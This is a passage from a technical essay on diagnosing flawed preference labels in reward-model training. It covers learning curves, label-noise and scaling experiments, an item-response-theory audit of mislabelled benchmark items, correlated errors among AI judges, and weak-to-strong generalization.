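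Fitting software will usually return a floor whether or not the data can support one. In *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026), each curve had three free parameters and was fitted to seven data points, and all 1,648 fits converged. Convergence means only that the software found a best fit. For better checks, *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends repeating runs with different seeds and holding back some of the measured scales to see whether the curve predicts them. Developers can also compare the fitted floor with a noise floor estimated from repeated labels. If the fitted floor is much higher, noise is unlikely to explain all of it.

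The shape of a curve is also a poor guide to why learning is slow. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) describes three mechanisms that produce power-law curves of indistinguishable shape. In one, the learner gradually learns a long tail of rare situations. In another, the curve averages over learners that improve at different rates. A reward model that improves slowly may only need more examples of unusual prompts.

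### When a flat curve is still rising

Some learning curves may have no floor or ceiling. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, measured how far a reward model can improve a language model's responses as the reward model learns from more comparisons. They used a large "gold" reward model, with 70 billion parameters, to stand in for the true preference so that they could measure errors exactly. The gold model labelled 300,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of those pairs.

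They then took 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each. The proxy chose the best of N responses, and the gold model scored its choice. For each number of comparisons, they recorded the highest average gold score at any N. The improvement over an average response was roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is a limit on how far the language model may drift from its starting point, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence.

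The theory behind the law treats the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the expected maximum of m normal draws grows only as the square root of log m. Once log M exceeds the limit K, more comparisons bring no further gain, because the language model is not allowed to drift far enough to use what the reward model has learned. Neither the reward model nor its labels cause the resulting plateau.

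The evidence for very slow growth is strong. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The evidence for the square root of log M over plain log M is weaker. Plain log M explained 99.0% for the smallest proxy, though the square root fit significantly better for the two larger ones. All four formulas grow without limit, so the comparison cannot rule out a curve that eventually levels off. Larger values of M also included more prompts, at 300 comparisons each, so some of the gain may come from more varied prompts rather than more labels.

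Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with noisy labels for the two smaller proxies. They drew each label at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The square-root law still explained about 95% of the variation. This noise is mild because it mostly affects pairs with similar scores.

If the gain is exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 2.9%. A further 10% would take about 4.2 million comparisons, 14 times as many. A developer with a noisy test could easily mistake this slow growth for a plateau. The three-point formula leads to the opposite kind of mistake. For the gains that the law predicts at 75,000, 150,000 and 300,000 comparisons, the formula gives a ceiling at nearly twice the last gain, although the law has no ceiling.

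The law describes gold reward and not held-out accuracy, which cannot rise above 100%. But accuracy can also improve slowly for a long time. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites one dataset on which each doubling of the data added about 1.1% to accuracy, up to 65,000 examples, and another on which accuracy was still improving at 2.9 million. In the paper's own experiments, reward models trained on HH-RLHF needed only 10–25% of the data to reach 95% of their final accuracy, while those trained on the safety dataset SafeRLHF needed at least half. Plateaus can also end abruptly. The training loss of the reward model WorldPM, for example, dropped suddenly late in training.

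A flat curve may also reflect the quality of the added data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that combining almost all popular public preference datasets did not outperform its own curated mixture. A complete report of a plateau would therefore give the size of the last improvement, its measurement error and the source of the added pairs.

### Adding wrong labels on purpose

Researchers can also make the labels worse and measure how the error changes. Shen and colleagues flipped a growing share of labels in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They report that performance was unaffected until they had flipped 30–40% of the labels.

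With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. These percentages make the loss look smaller than it is, because guessing is right half of the time. A model with a peak accuracy of 70% would keep 71% of it by guessing. For that model, keeping 95% means an accuracy of 66.5%, and keeping 79% means about 55%, which is a loss of nearly three-quarters of its advantage over guessing.

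Random flips do limited damage because they weaken preferences without reversing them. If raters prefer a response with probability p, and a share η of labels is then flipped at random, the recorded labels favour it with probability η + (1 − 2η)p. With 30% flipped, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.66 and one of 0.6 becomes 0.54. Both are still above one half, so the flips mainly raise the amount of data needed, and a dataset that is larger than necessary can still be large enough. HH-RLHF does not fit this explanation well, because it seemed to have more data than it needed, yet it suffered the largest loss for three of the four base models.

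The flips also moved the models' predictions towards 0.5. On UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by a language model, flipping 30% of the labels reduced calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies. The drop here only reflects less confident predictions, although a lower error is usually better. A model that assigns 50% to every pair has zero calibration error by this measure but can't distinguish better responses from worse ones.

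Later experiments suggest that accuracy understates the harm from flawed labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, flipping 10% of the labels in HH-RLHF lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, but the reward model changed its choice on 11% of test pairs. With half of the labels flipped, using the reward model to choose the best of up to 64 responses was no better than choosing at random, even though its scores kept rising. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), a language model trained by reinforcement learning with a clean reward model won 74.3% of comparisons, while one trained with a noisy reward model won 48.7%.

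*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones, which introduces fewer errors than flipping the same number of labels because some replacements are correct by chance. Average accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were replaced, and to 53.2%, close to guessing, when all of them were. Accuracy fell more steeply on reasoning and difficult chat questions than on safety questions, so a stable average can hide a large loss on the hardest prompts.

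This robustness does not extend to systematic errors, which can reverse a preference instead of weakening it. If raters consistently choose the worse response on a recognisable 30% of pairs, a perfect learner gets exactly those pairs wrong, and more data only increases its confidence in the wrong answers.

Experiments with targeted errors support the same conclusion. When *Aligning to Illusions* reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences, the reward models lost nearly all of their signal, but they kept most of it when the 30% with the largest differences were reversed. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made the chance of a label flip depend on features of the example, such as length. As flips increased, performance dropped quickly for DPO and SimPO, which train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

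Some systematic errors are harmless. *Beyond Binary Preferences* also tested a consistent shift in graded labels, and average accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, perhaps because such a shift changes the strength of a preference more often than its direction. To run a realistic test, developers would need to know which pairs their raters get wrong and in which direction, and they can't learn that from a learning curve or from flipping labels at random.

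## What does it show if a larger reward model does better?

A scaling ablation trains reward models of several sizes on the same preference pairs, whereas a learning curve keeps the model fixed and varies the amount of data. If a larger model correctly ranks pairs that a smaller one gets wrong, then either the labels contained enough information to learn the right ranking, or the larger model could already produce it before training on them. In both cases, the smaller model's limits contributed to its errors.

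### Designing the comparison

The models should come from one family, because base models differ in much more than size. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, replacing the largest Qwen3 model with a Llama-3.1 model of the same size, trained on the same pairs, raised accuracy on RMB by 6.3 percentage points. That is nearly as much as the gain from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest.

Each model size needs its own learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. A rate that suits a small model may be wrong for a large one, and the resulting loss of accuracy can look like a plateau.

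Each size also needs several training runs with different random seeds. On another benchmark, the four Qwen3 models scored 67.5, 72.9, 69.5 and 73.3, from smallest to largest. The dip at 4 billion parameters may be real or due to chance, and we can't tell which from one model per size. Some comparisons, such as *RewardBench 2* (2025), report the best model across several settings and seeds. The best of ten runs will usually beat the best of two, so every size should get the same number of runs.

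Developers should also report each model's error on a sample of the training pairs, measured after training. If the small model cannot fit pairs that the large one fits, it probably lacks capacity. If both fit the training pairs equally well but only the large one does well on new pairs, they differ in how they generalise, which may depend more on what they learned in pretraining than on capacity.

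Finally, someone has to check the test labels separately. Each possible result has a rival explanation, and several of these involve the test:

| Error as models get larger | What it suggests | A rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | The smaller model's limits caused some of its errors | The larger model copies the raters' bias more exactly, and the test labels share that bias |
| Stays level | The remaining error comes from the labels | The larger model has too few pairs, or the test labels hide its gains |
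| Rises | The larger model fits noise in the training labels | The training settings suit only the smaller model, or the models come from different families |

Circular preferences can also cause a plateau.

### Fifteen million forum votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, collected questions from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. For each question, they paired two answers with different net votes and labelled the one with more votes as better. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million of these pairs, using each pair once. They then measured each model's loss on 12 test sets from other sources.

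Three of the test sets are adversarial. They pair a good answer with one that reads well but contains a factual error, strays off topic or leaves something out. The loss on these tests fell as a power law with more data at all three model sizes.

Six test sets are objective, meaning that the correct answer is known. They cover coding, maths, expert knowledge and following instructions. Here the benefit of more data depended on the size of the model:

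| Parameters | Loss on the objective tests as data increased |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Did not improve on any test |
| 7 billion | Fell slightly on two tests, but rose on harder ones such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions |
| 72 billion | Fell on all six |

The largest model improved on GPQA as it learned from more forum votes, while the 7-billion-parameter model's loss rose. Both models learned from the same votes, so the votes alone cannot explain the smaller model's failure. A developer who had trained only the smaller model might well have concluded that forum users prefer wrong answers.

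The remaining three test sets are subjective and record the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena (a public site for comparing chatbots), HelpSteer2's trained annotators, and GPT-4. At every model size, the loss on these tests soon levelled off or began to rise, and the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models performed about the same. Extra capacity seems to have stopped helping here, with the labels setting the limit.

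One weakness of the design is that Wang and colleagues used the same learning rate at every size, after comparing three rates on the 7-billion-parameter model alone. The three rates gave similar results there, but the chosen rate may not have been equally good for a model ten times larger.

The 72-billion-parameter run also shows the risk of judging a model too early in training. Its training loss fell slowly until about 12.6 million pairs, more than 80% of the way through, then dropped suddenly while the gradients spiked. Anyone extrapolating from the first 10 million pairs would not have predicted this drop. The team believes the model had found a more general way to represent preferences, but that interpretation rests on one run.

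### Test labels that hide a gain

Wang and colleagues suspected that the subjective tests were rewarding style. To check, they replaced the difference between a reward model's two scores, D, with

R = αD + βZ,

where Z records how the two responses differ in length and in their numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. They chose the weights α and β that best fitted the test labels, and compared the results with those for β = 0, which leaves style out. The extra term supplies whatever liking for style the raters had, so a reward model no longer loses marks for not sharing it.

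With this adjustment, the largest model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on the subjective tests, except on GPT-4's labels, where it remained slightly behind. The adjustment made little difference on HelpSteer2, whose annotators followed detailed guidelines, but a large difference on the Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 labels. So part of the apparent plateau came from the test labels.

Style hid the gain because larger models depended on it less. Early in training, the models were right on 82% of the forum pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which voters preferred the shorter one. Accuracy then stayed about the same on the first group and slowly rose on the second. Throughout training, the models' choices correlated with length more strongly than the voters' choices did, and this gap shrank with more data and more parameters. At least some of the length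 bias therefore arose because the models failed to learn what the votes contained.

The adjustment does not prove that the raters were wrong, since longer answers are sometimes better. It also explains only the difference between model sizes. Even after the adjustment, the loss on the subjective tests did not fall with more data. Wang and colleagues can only suggest that forum voters and the test raters disagree about other things too.

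But some of the test labels are plainly wrong. In one Chatbot Arena prompt, the user asks whether a + c must divide b + d when a divides b and c divides d. One answer claims to prove that it must, and the other gives a counterexample: 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. The rater chose the false proof. The reward model preferred the counterexample, so its correct judgement counted as an error. Wang and colleagues picked this example by hand, so it can't be used to estimate how common such labels are.

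A test can be poor even if its labels are correct. In one objective coding test, the length of Claude 3 Haiku's answers correlated strongly and negatively with their correctness (−0.62), so a reward model could do well on them by choosing the shorter answer. Wang and colleagues removed these answers from the test.

The same problem affects tests of how useful a reward model is. Wang and colleagues had their models choose the best of 256 responses to each prompt, and scored the choices with two automated evaluations. The largest model did clearly better on Arena Hard, whose judge is told to value concise answers. Alpaca Eval, whose judge is told only to pick the best output, showed little difference between the models until they adjusted for style. The largest model's scores peaked after 600,000 training pairs on Alpaca Eval but kept improving until 10 million on Arena Hard, so a developer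 using Alpaca Eval alone would have stopped collecting data too soon.

### When the larger model has too little data

A larger model may also need more pairs before its advantage appears. Wang and colleagues trained the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models on three smaller preference datasets, without the forum votes, and tested them on the maths part of RM-Bench:

| Training data | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters | Gain |
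|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs | 70.7 | 72.8 | 2.1 |
| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 pairs | 72.1 | 73.7 | 1.6 |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 pairs | 76.6 | 87.8 | 11.3 |

With either of the smaller datasets, making the reward model ten times larger appears to help very little. The datasets also differ in content, so dataset size may not be the only reason for the jump.

Luo and colleagues proved an error bound that describes this trade-off. Its estimation term grows with network size, roughly as √(Dp/N) for a network with depth D and p parameters trained on N pairs, while its approximation term shrinks as the network gets wider and deeper. For a fixed N, the bound is therefore lowest at some intermediate size, which increases with N.

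If developers choose the size well, the bound on regret shrinks roughly as

N^(−β / ((d + 2β)(3 − 2α))).

Regret is the true reward lost by picking the response that the reward model ranks highest. In the bound on regret, d is the number of input variables, β measures how smooth the true reward is, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how clearly raters prefer the best response. With d = 10 and β = 2, doubling the data lowers the bound by about 9% when α is near 1 and by about 3% when α is near 0. With d = 1,000, doubling the data lowers it by less than 0.2% even when preferences are clear. The bound therefore cannot predict how much data a language model needs, but it explains why ambiguous labels slow learning at every size.

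Luo and colleagues tested the trade-off on an artificial task with ten input variables and a known reward. They trained networks with 64 to about 20 million parameters on 16,384 pairs, repeating each setting 50 times. Regret fell as the networks grew, stayed low over a wide range of sizes, and then rose. They had drawn every label from the correct probabilities, so the rise came from fitting random variation. Worse performance at larger sizes is therefore not evidence that the labels are biased.

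In another simulation, they fixed the network at four layers of 64 units and made between 10% and 80% of the training pairs ambiguous, leaving the test pairs unaltered. For each ambiguous pair, they reset the chance that the rater prefers the first response to a random value between 40% and 60%. As the share of ambiguous pairs rose, regret increased and varied more between runs. A developer could not tell from high regret alone whether the labels were ambiguous or the network was the wrong size.

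These simulations varied size and ambiguity separately, so they do not show whether a larger network is less affected by ambiguous labels. Shen and colleagues varied size and noise together, and found that random label flips affected reward models of different sizes similarly. Their models were pretrained, whereas the simulated networks were trained from scratch and were probably easier to overfit.

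Published comparisons of reward models contain declines too. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, point to two sets of scalar reward models, which output only a number, where the smaller model did better on average:

| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7 billion | 87.6 | 67.1 | 67.1 |
| InternLM2, 20 billion | 90.2 | 68.3 | 62.9 |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 92.5 | 70.1 | 69.3 |
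| Skywork, 27 billion | 93.8 | 67.3 | 60.2 |

Neither pair is good evidence that size hurts. The larger InternLM2 model scored higher on two of the three benchmarks, and the averages of the scores shown differ by only about 0.1 points. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) built its smaller model on Llama-3.1 and its larger one on Gemma-2, so they differ in more than size. The biggest losses are on RMB, whose labels come mainly from GPT-4. The largest WorldPM model was also still behind on those labels after the adjustment for style, so some of the decline may come from the test.

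### Reasoning as extra capacity

A scalar reward model produces its score in a single pass through its layers. A generative reward model produces its judgment as text and can generate reasoning first. That reasoning adds computation for each pair without adding parameters, so it is another form of capacity.

RM-R1 is a generative reward model that first classifies a prompt as a reasoning task or ordinary conversation. For reasoning tasks, such as maths or coding, it solves the problem itself and compares both responses with its solution. For conversation, it writes a list of criteria and applies them. Chen and colleagues trained it to imitate examples of such reasoning written by stronger models, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts.

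Larger versions did better on each of the three benchmarks. The models, all built on Qwen2.5, averaged 73.9 with 7 billion parameters, 77.8 with 14 billion and 81.2 with 32 billion. The training also improved larger models by a greater percentage. Chen and colleagues see this as strong support for a scaling law and extend the trend to 72 billion parameters, but three sizes are too few to establish a scaling law.

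They contrast these results with the declines in the older scalar models. That contrast cannot show that reasoning made the difference, because the base models, data and training methods changed as well. A better comparison in the same paper uses the same training data with and without reasoning:

| Training of the 32-billion-parameter model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
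| Answers only | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Reasoning examples, then answers only | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 | 77.8 |
| Reasoning examples, then reinforcement learning | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |

The answer-only model made errors that the reasoning model avoided after learning from the same preference labels, so those labels were not the only cause. The reasoning model also learned from the stronger models' examples, but the middle row suggests that these examples do little for a model that then learns to answer directly. The reasoning model may still need them, since the best reasoning model trained without them scored 90.8 on RewardBench, no better than the answer-only model.

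Chen and colleagues also varied how many tokens (pieces of text, roughly word-sized) a 14-billion-parameter model could use to reason about each judgement, from 512 to 8,192 in both training and testing. Its average score rose as the limit increased. A developer who suspects a capacity limit could try allowing longer reasoning before paying for a larger model.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to compare short stories. Some judges answered directly and others reasoned first. A 32-billion-parameter gold model, trained on Reddit votes, labeled both the training and test pairs, so the training labels matched the target by construction. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge still disagreed with the gold model on about 17% of test pairs. Limited capacity, limited data and any inconsistency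 in the gold model's verdicts could all contribute to this error, but rater bias could not.

Raychev and colleagues then used the judges to train story-writing models. The writer produced two stories, the judge picked one, and the writer learned from the choice. The gold model rated the results on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 100 points usually means winning about 64% of comparisons. For a writer with 4 billion parameters, the highest ratings were:

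| Judge's parameters | Judge answers directly | Judge reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1549 | 1507 |
| 14 billion | 1719 | 1451 |

A 4-billion-parameter judge that answered directly led to a peak score of 1488. Results kept improving with larger judges of this kind, even when the judge was larger than the writer. Among reasoning judges, the largest did slightly worse than the second largest.

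Reasoning judges were more accurate on the test pairs than judges that answered directly at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings, the writer reached a higher peak with the direct judge. In a separate experiment, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. Someone who ran a scaling ablation and measured only held-out accuracy would have picked the less useful judge in these cases.

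This reversal may not hold more widely. Raychev and colleagues did not average over seeds, and they trained the two kinds of judge by different methods. The gold model also answers directly and comes from the same model family as the judges, so it may share preferences with the direct judges. When the researchers asked a different, larger Qwen3 model to compare the stories, it favoured the direct judges' writers in only 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

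### Parameters or knowledge?

The labels may still be flawed even if a larger reward model does better. In *CHEEMS*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on the same Chinese preference dataset, and accuracy on human-labelled tests rose with size. They also kept the size at 72 billion parameters and varied the labels. The model trained on human labels was right on 85.2% of comparisons from public prompts, while the model trained on GPT-4o's labels was right on 77.8%, even though the dataset contains almost nine times as many comparisons labelled by GPT-4o as by humans.

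The human labels had an advantage on this test because people had labelled the test data by the same procedure. But they also led to a higher score on RewardBench, an English benchmark from a different source (89.7 against 82.2). In this experiment, size limited the small models, and the labels still limited the largest one. Developers can see both effects if they vary both model size and label source in the same experiment.

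A gain from a larger reward model is hard to interpret mainly because a larger model usually has more pretrained knowledge as well as more parameters. Knowledge and earlier training matter even when size is fixed. *RewardBench 2* trained reward models from several versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and every version with further training after pretraining gave better results than the original. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* trained many base models on the same small dataset and also found large differences. But Wen and colleagues saw no significant difference between starting from pretrained Qwen2.5 models and starting from versions tuned to follow instructions.

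WorldPM offers a way to compare parameters with earlier training directly. Wang and colleagues trained models on HelpSteer2 with and without the forum votes as a preliminary stage:

| Model before training on HelpSteer2 | RM-Bench maths | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 70.7 | 63.6 |
| 7 billion parameters, trained on forum votes | 76.0 | 66.5 |
| 72 billion parameters | 72.8 | 70.2 |

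On maths, training the small model on the forum votes improved it more than a tenfold increase in parameters would have. A developer who compared only the first and last rows would have seen a gain from size and might have bought a larger model, even though training the smaller one further worked better. On MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge of many subjects, the votes closed less than half of the gap to the larger model, probably because the larger model contained more knowledge.

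A gain from size can therefore reveal a capacity limit without showing that the smaller model had too few parameters. One test is to add a reference answer to the prompt and score the same pairs again. If the smaller model now ranks them correctly, it probably lacked the knowledge before. If it still fails, it may be unable to use the answer, or it may have learned to score responses on something other than correctness.

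## Do stronger models move towards a disputed label or away from it?

Average accuracy in a scaling ablation can hide opposite changes on individual pairs. On one pair, weak models disagree with the label and strong models match it, so the weak models' errors seem to come from limited capacity. On another, weak models are split and the strongest ones reject the label, so the label is suspect.

This test needs models of different ability but no new labels. It assumes that stronger models are more likely to match a correct label. The assumption can fail if strong models share a bias or were trained on the flawed labels.

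### An audit of 20,986 test items

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) applied the test to seven benchmarks. Four of them, including RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, contain preference comparisons, and the other three contain multiple-choice questions in maths and science. They collected answers to 20,986 items from 114 models released between 2023 and 2026, six of them reward models.

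Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of the questions from the same set of answers. In the four-parameter version, a model of ability θ matches the label with probability

P(match) = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b)),

where σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The difficulty b sets where the curve bends, and a sets how sharply. A very weak model matches the label with probability c, and an arbitrarily strong one with probability d, the ceiling. The ceiling should be near 1 for a correct label and near 0 for a wrong one. With a = 2, b = 1 and c = 0.5, the two curves are:

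| Model's ability | Matches the label if d = 1 | Matches the label if d = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 51% | 49% |
| 0 | 56% | 44% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 94% | 6% |

Weak models say almost nothing about which curve is right, so the test depends on the strongest models available.

Land and Bikel estimated each model's ability from how often it matched the labels, some of which are wrong. To limit the effect of those errors, they used only the 16,300 items on which models with higher accuracy on the rest of the same subset were more likely to succeed. They then held the abilities fixed and fitted a separate curve to each of 19,164 items. This works only if most labels are right. If most of a benchmark's labels shared a bias, the models with the same bias would be rated the most able, and the method could flag the correct labels instead.

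The obvious flag is a low fitted ceiling, but it ranks items poorly. Nearly two-thirds of the ceilings came out above 0.999, and the fitting software sometimes settled on a poor solution, such as a ceiling of 0.73 for an item that strong models clearly rejected. Land and Bikel instead fitted each item twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0, and took the difference:

Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1).

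Here ℓ is the log-likelihood of the models' answers, averaged over the models, with the best-fitting a, b and c. A positive Δℓ means the falling curve fits the answers better. One RM-Bench item has a Δℓ of 0.385, so the falling curve makes a typical answer about 1.47 times as probable. Its prompt asks for a JavaScript function that returns two counts. The response labelled as better puts them in round brackets instead of square ones, so it returns only the second count.

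The method flagged 874 items, about 5% of those fitted. Among the 200 with the highest Δℓ, 95% were mislabelled, excluding items where either answer was defensible. With those items included, 81% of all flagged items had a bad label, compared with 3% of unflagged items. Because the unflagged group is much larger, it still contained roughly 550 bad labels, compared with about 710 in the flagged group, so the method missed around two-fifths of them.

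These verdicts came from another AI model, GPT-5.4, which read each item along with arguments from up to three models on each side and decided whether the label was right. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models, though removing it barely changed the ranking. A bias common to GPT-5.4 and the other strong models would still make the flags look more accurate than they are. Land and Bikel also reviewed the items with a Δℓ above 0.05 by hand, except for the expert-level science questions, and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes endorsed a label when both answers were acceptable.

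Ranking items by how often the ten most able models rejected the label was simpler than fitting curves and nearly as accurate, with 91.5% precision in the top 200. With only seven models, simple disagreement did slightly better than the fitted curves, with 75% precision against 71% in the top 100. A developer with only a few models could therefore skip the curve fitting.

Before fitting the curves, Land and Bikel set aside the items on which every model gave the same answer, because neither curve is informative for them. On 27 of these items, all the generative models rejected the label. Land and Bikel inspected those 27 labels and judged 22 wrong and five subjective.

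### Where the bad labels came from

The most common source was a mechanical labelling rule. For some RM-Bench items, the benchmark's builders took a good response, inserted errors into a copy, and labelled the original as better. They also wrote short and long versions of each. In one resulting pair, the "better" response to a programming request only restates the request in one sentence, while the "worse" one contains a working program.

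Other errors came from older datasets. One question in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, asks how many apples two people eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The answer is 240, but the dataset gives 150. A later multiple-choice version kept 150 as the answer and did not include 240 among the options.

The items in the third group had no single best answer. Some multiple-choice questions listed the same answer twice in different notation, and one preference pair contained the same program twice, with different explanations.

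The RM-Bench chat items also show that a bad label can be hard to distinguish from a bias that models share. In the hard version, a terse correct response is paired with a longer, formatted response that contains an error. In the easy version, the correct response has the longer format. The method flagged 32% of the hard items but only 15% of the easy ones. Both versions use the same underlying responses, so the difference must come mainly from style. Land and Bikel argue that many of the terse responses are too short to be useful, so the labels that prefer them are wrong. But the benchmark was designed to detect models that favor style over substance, and strong models with that weakness would produce the same pattern. The models' answers alone cannot show which explanation is right, because that depends on the target preference.

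### A reward model that agreed with the mistakes

Most of the reward models in the audit rejected the suspect labels at about the same rate. The exception was Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which agreed with 78% of the detected mislabels on the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for its peers.

Land and Bikel offer two explanations. The model's training data, 40 million pairs drawn from public preference datasets, may have included some of the test items, or its developers may have tuned their data and choice of model to the benchmarks. Land and Bikel could not check for overlap because the training data for this version is not public.

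In either case, the model's agreement is not evidence that the labels are right. A developer who applies the direction-of-change test to training data has the same problem, because a large reward model may match a label only because it has memorised it. One precaution is to split the data into parts and judge each pair only with models trained on the other parts. This prevents a model from memorising the label it is judging, but not from learning a bias that runs through the whole dataset.

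### When strong models share a mistake

The audit flagged six of the 165 science questions it used from GPQA Diamond. Experts had written and checked the answers, so Land and Bikel treated them as correct and counted the six as false alarms. Weak models guessed almost at random on these questions, while strong models settled on the same plausible wrong answer. As models improve, they can develop the same misconception before they learn enough to avoid it.

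Several studies suggest that models often make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models agree beyond what their accuracies would predict, and found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports more similar errors among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. On questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

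Models can also give higher marks to models similar to themselves. When Goel and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B to mark open-ended answers, it accepted 71% of those from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the same questions, scoring 51% against the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

More judges do not help much if their errors are correlated. The nine AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had an average error correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts k judges with average correlation φ into

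k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones, which gives 2.18 here. At the same correlation, 114 judges would be worth only about 2.5. Land and Bikel excluded models with nearly identical answers, but they acknowledge that their panel also contains fewer than 114 independent opinions.

Choosing judges from different model families is a weak remedy for shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' internal states, that share rose slightly.

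The same paper describes a check that needs no labels. It gives each model two claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. A developer could adapt this to preferences by asking each judge, in separate prompts, whether A is better than B and whether B is better than A. The check misses judges that consistently prefer the worse response, which is how a shared bias towards length or formatting would usually appear.

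### Training a strong model on weak labels

The audit used models that already existed. Another way to see how a strong model treats flawed labels is to train it on them. In weak-to-strong training, researchers first train a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels. The supervisor then labels new examples, mistakes included, and a larger model, the student, learns from those labels. A copy of the larger model trained on correct labels provides a ceiling. The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

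(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy).

If the supervisor is right on 60% of pairs, the student on 61% and the ceiling model on 70%, the student has recovered 10% of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model.

That was roughly the typical result for reward models in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which introduced the method in 2023. Its students learned from labels on the preference data used for ChatGPT and almost never recovered more than 20% of the performance gap. On ordinary language tasks, the largest students often recovered over half.

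When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy against the correct labels rose and then fell, well before it had seen all the data once. It had not seen any pair twice, so it could not have been memorising individual pairs, and the researchers concluded that it was learning the supervisor's pattern of mistakes. Stopping each run at its best point would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap, but finding that point requires correct labels.

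A developer could look for the same rise and fall using a small set of trusted labels. If agreement with the recorded labels keeps improving during training while agreement with the trusted labels declines, the model is probably learning label errors. A capacity limit is unlikely to explain the pairs it starts to get wrong, since the same model ranked them correctly earlier.

The researchers also tried training the student to predict the text of the responses, without any preference labels, before training it on the weak labels. This recovered another 10–20 percentage points of the gap, even measured against a ceiling model that had the same extra training. Combined with stopping at the best point, it raised the total recovered to about 30–40%. Some of the apparent damage from weak labels therefore came from the student's poor preparation for the task.

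### What misfit can and cannot reveal

According to the misfit theorem in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, mentioned earlier, a student improves on its supervisor by at least its misfit with the weak labels. Let D(f, g) be the average squared difference between the outputs of f and g. For a student s, a supervisor w and the true rule t,

D(s, t) ≤ D(w, t) − D(s, w).

If the supervisor's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06.

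The proof is geometric. Training picks s, the rule in the student's class that is closest to the weak labels w. The class is convex and contains the true rule t, so it also contains every rule on the straight line from s to t. None of these rules is closer to w than s is, so the angle at s in the triangle formed by w, s and t must be at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from w to t is then at least the squared distance from w to s plus the squared distance from s to t, which is the theorem.

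The class is convex when training adjusts only the final linear layer, but generally not when it adjusts the whole network. Training must also find the fit with the lowest squared error on unlimited weak labels.

A second theorem relaxes two of these conditions. If the best rule in the class has an error of ε, this adds a term proportional to √ε to the bound. Training on n examples adds terms that shrink as n^(−1/4), so halving them takes 16 times as much data. With a small dataset or a limited student, the extra terms can easily exceed the guaranteed gain.

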